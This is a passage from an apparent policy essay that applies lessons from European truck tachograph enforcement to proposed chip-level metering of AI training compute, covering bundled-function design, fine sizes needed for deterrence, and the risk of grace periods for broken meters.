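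Anderson's 2020 review identifies a design mistake in European trucks that chip makers could repeat. The trucks' speed limiter takes its signal from the tachograph, so a driver who only wants to go faster has a reason to tamper with the device that records working hours. If one component of a chip counted operations, reported location and enforced a licence, an operator who objected to any of these functions would have a reason to attack all three.

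Penalties would have to be far larger than those for hauliers. To deter a company that cares only about money,

fine > gain from cheating ÷ chance of being caught.

With a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of €14,500 deters a driver who would gain less than €1,450. At the same odds, deterring a developer that expected to gain €10 million from an undeclared run would take a fine of more than €100 million. Drivers also tend to cheat repeatedly, which gives inspectors many chances to catch them, but a developer might need to hide only one run.

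The rules for broken meters matter as much as the fines. If a chip law gave operators 15 days to replace a broken meter, as truck drivers get to replace a card, the example cluster could reach the European threshold in that time without recording anything.
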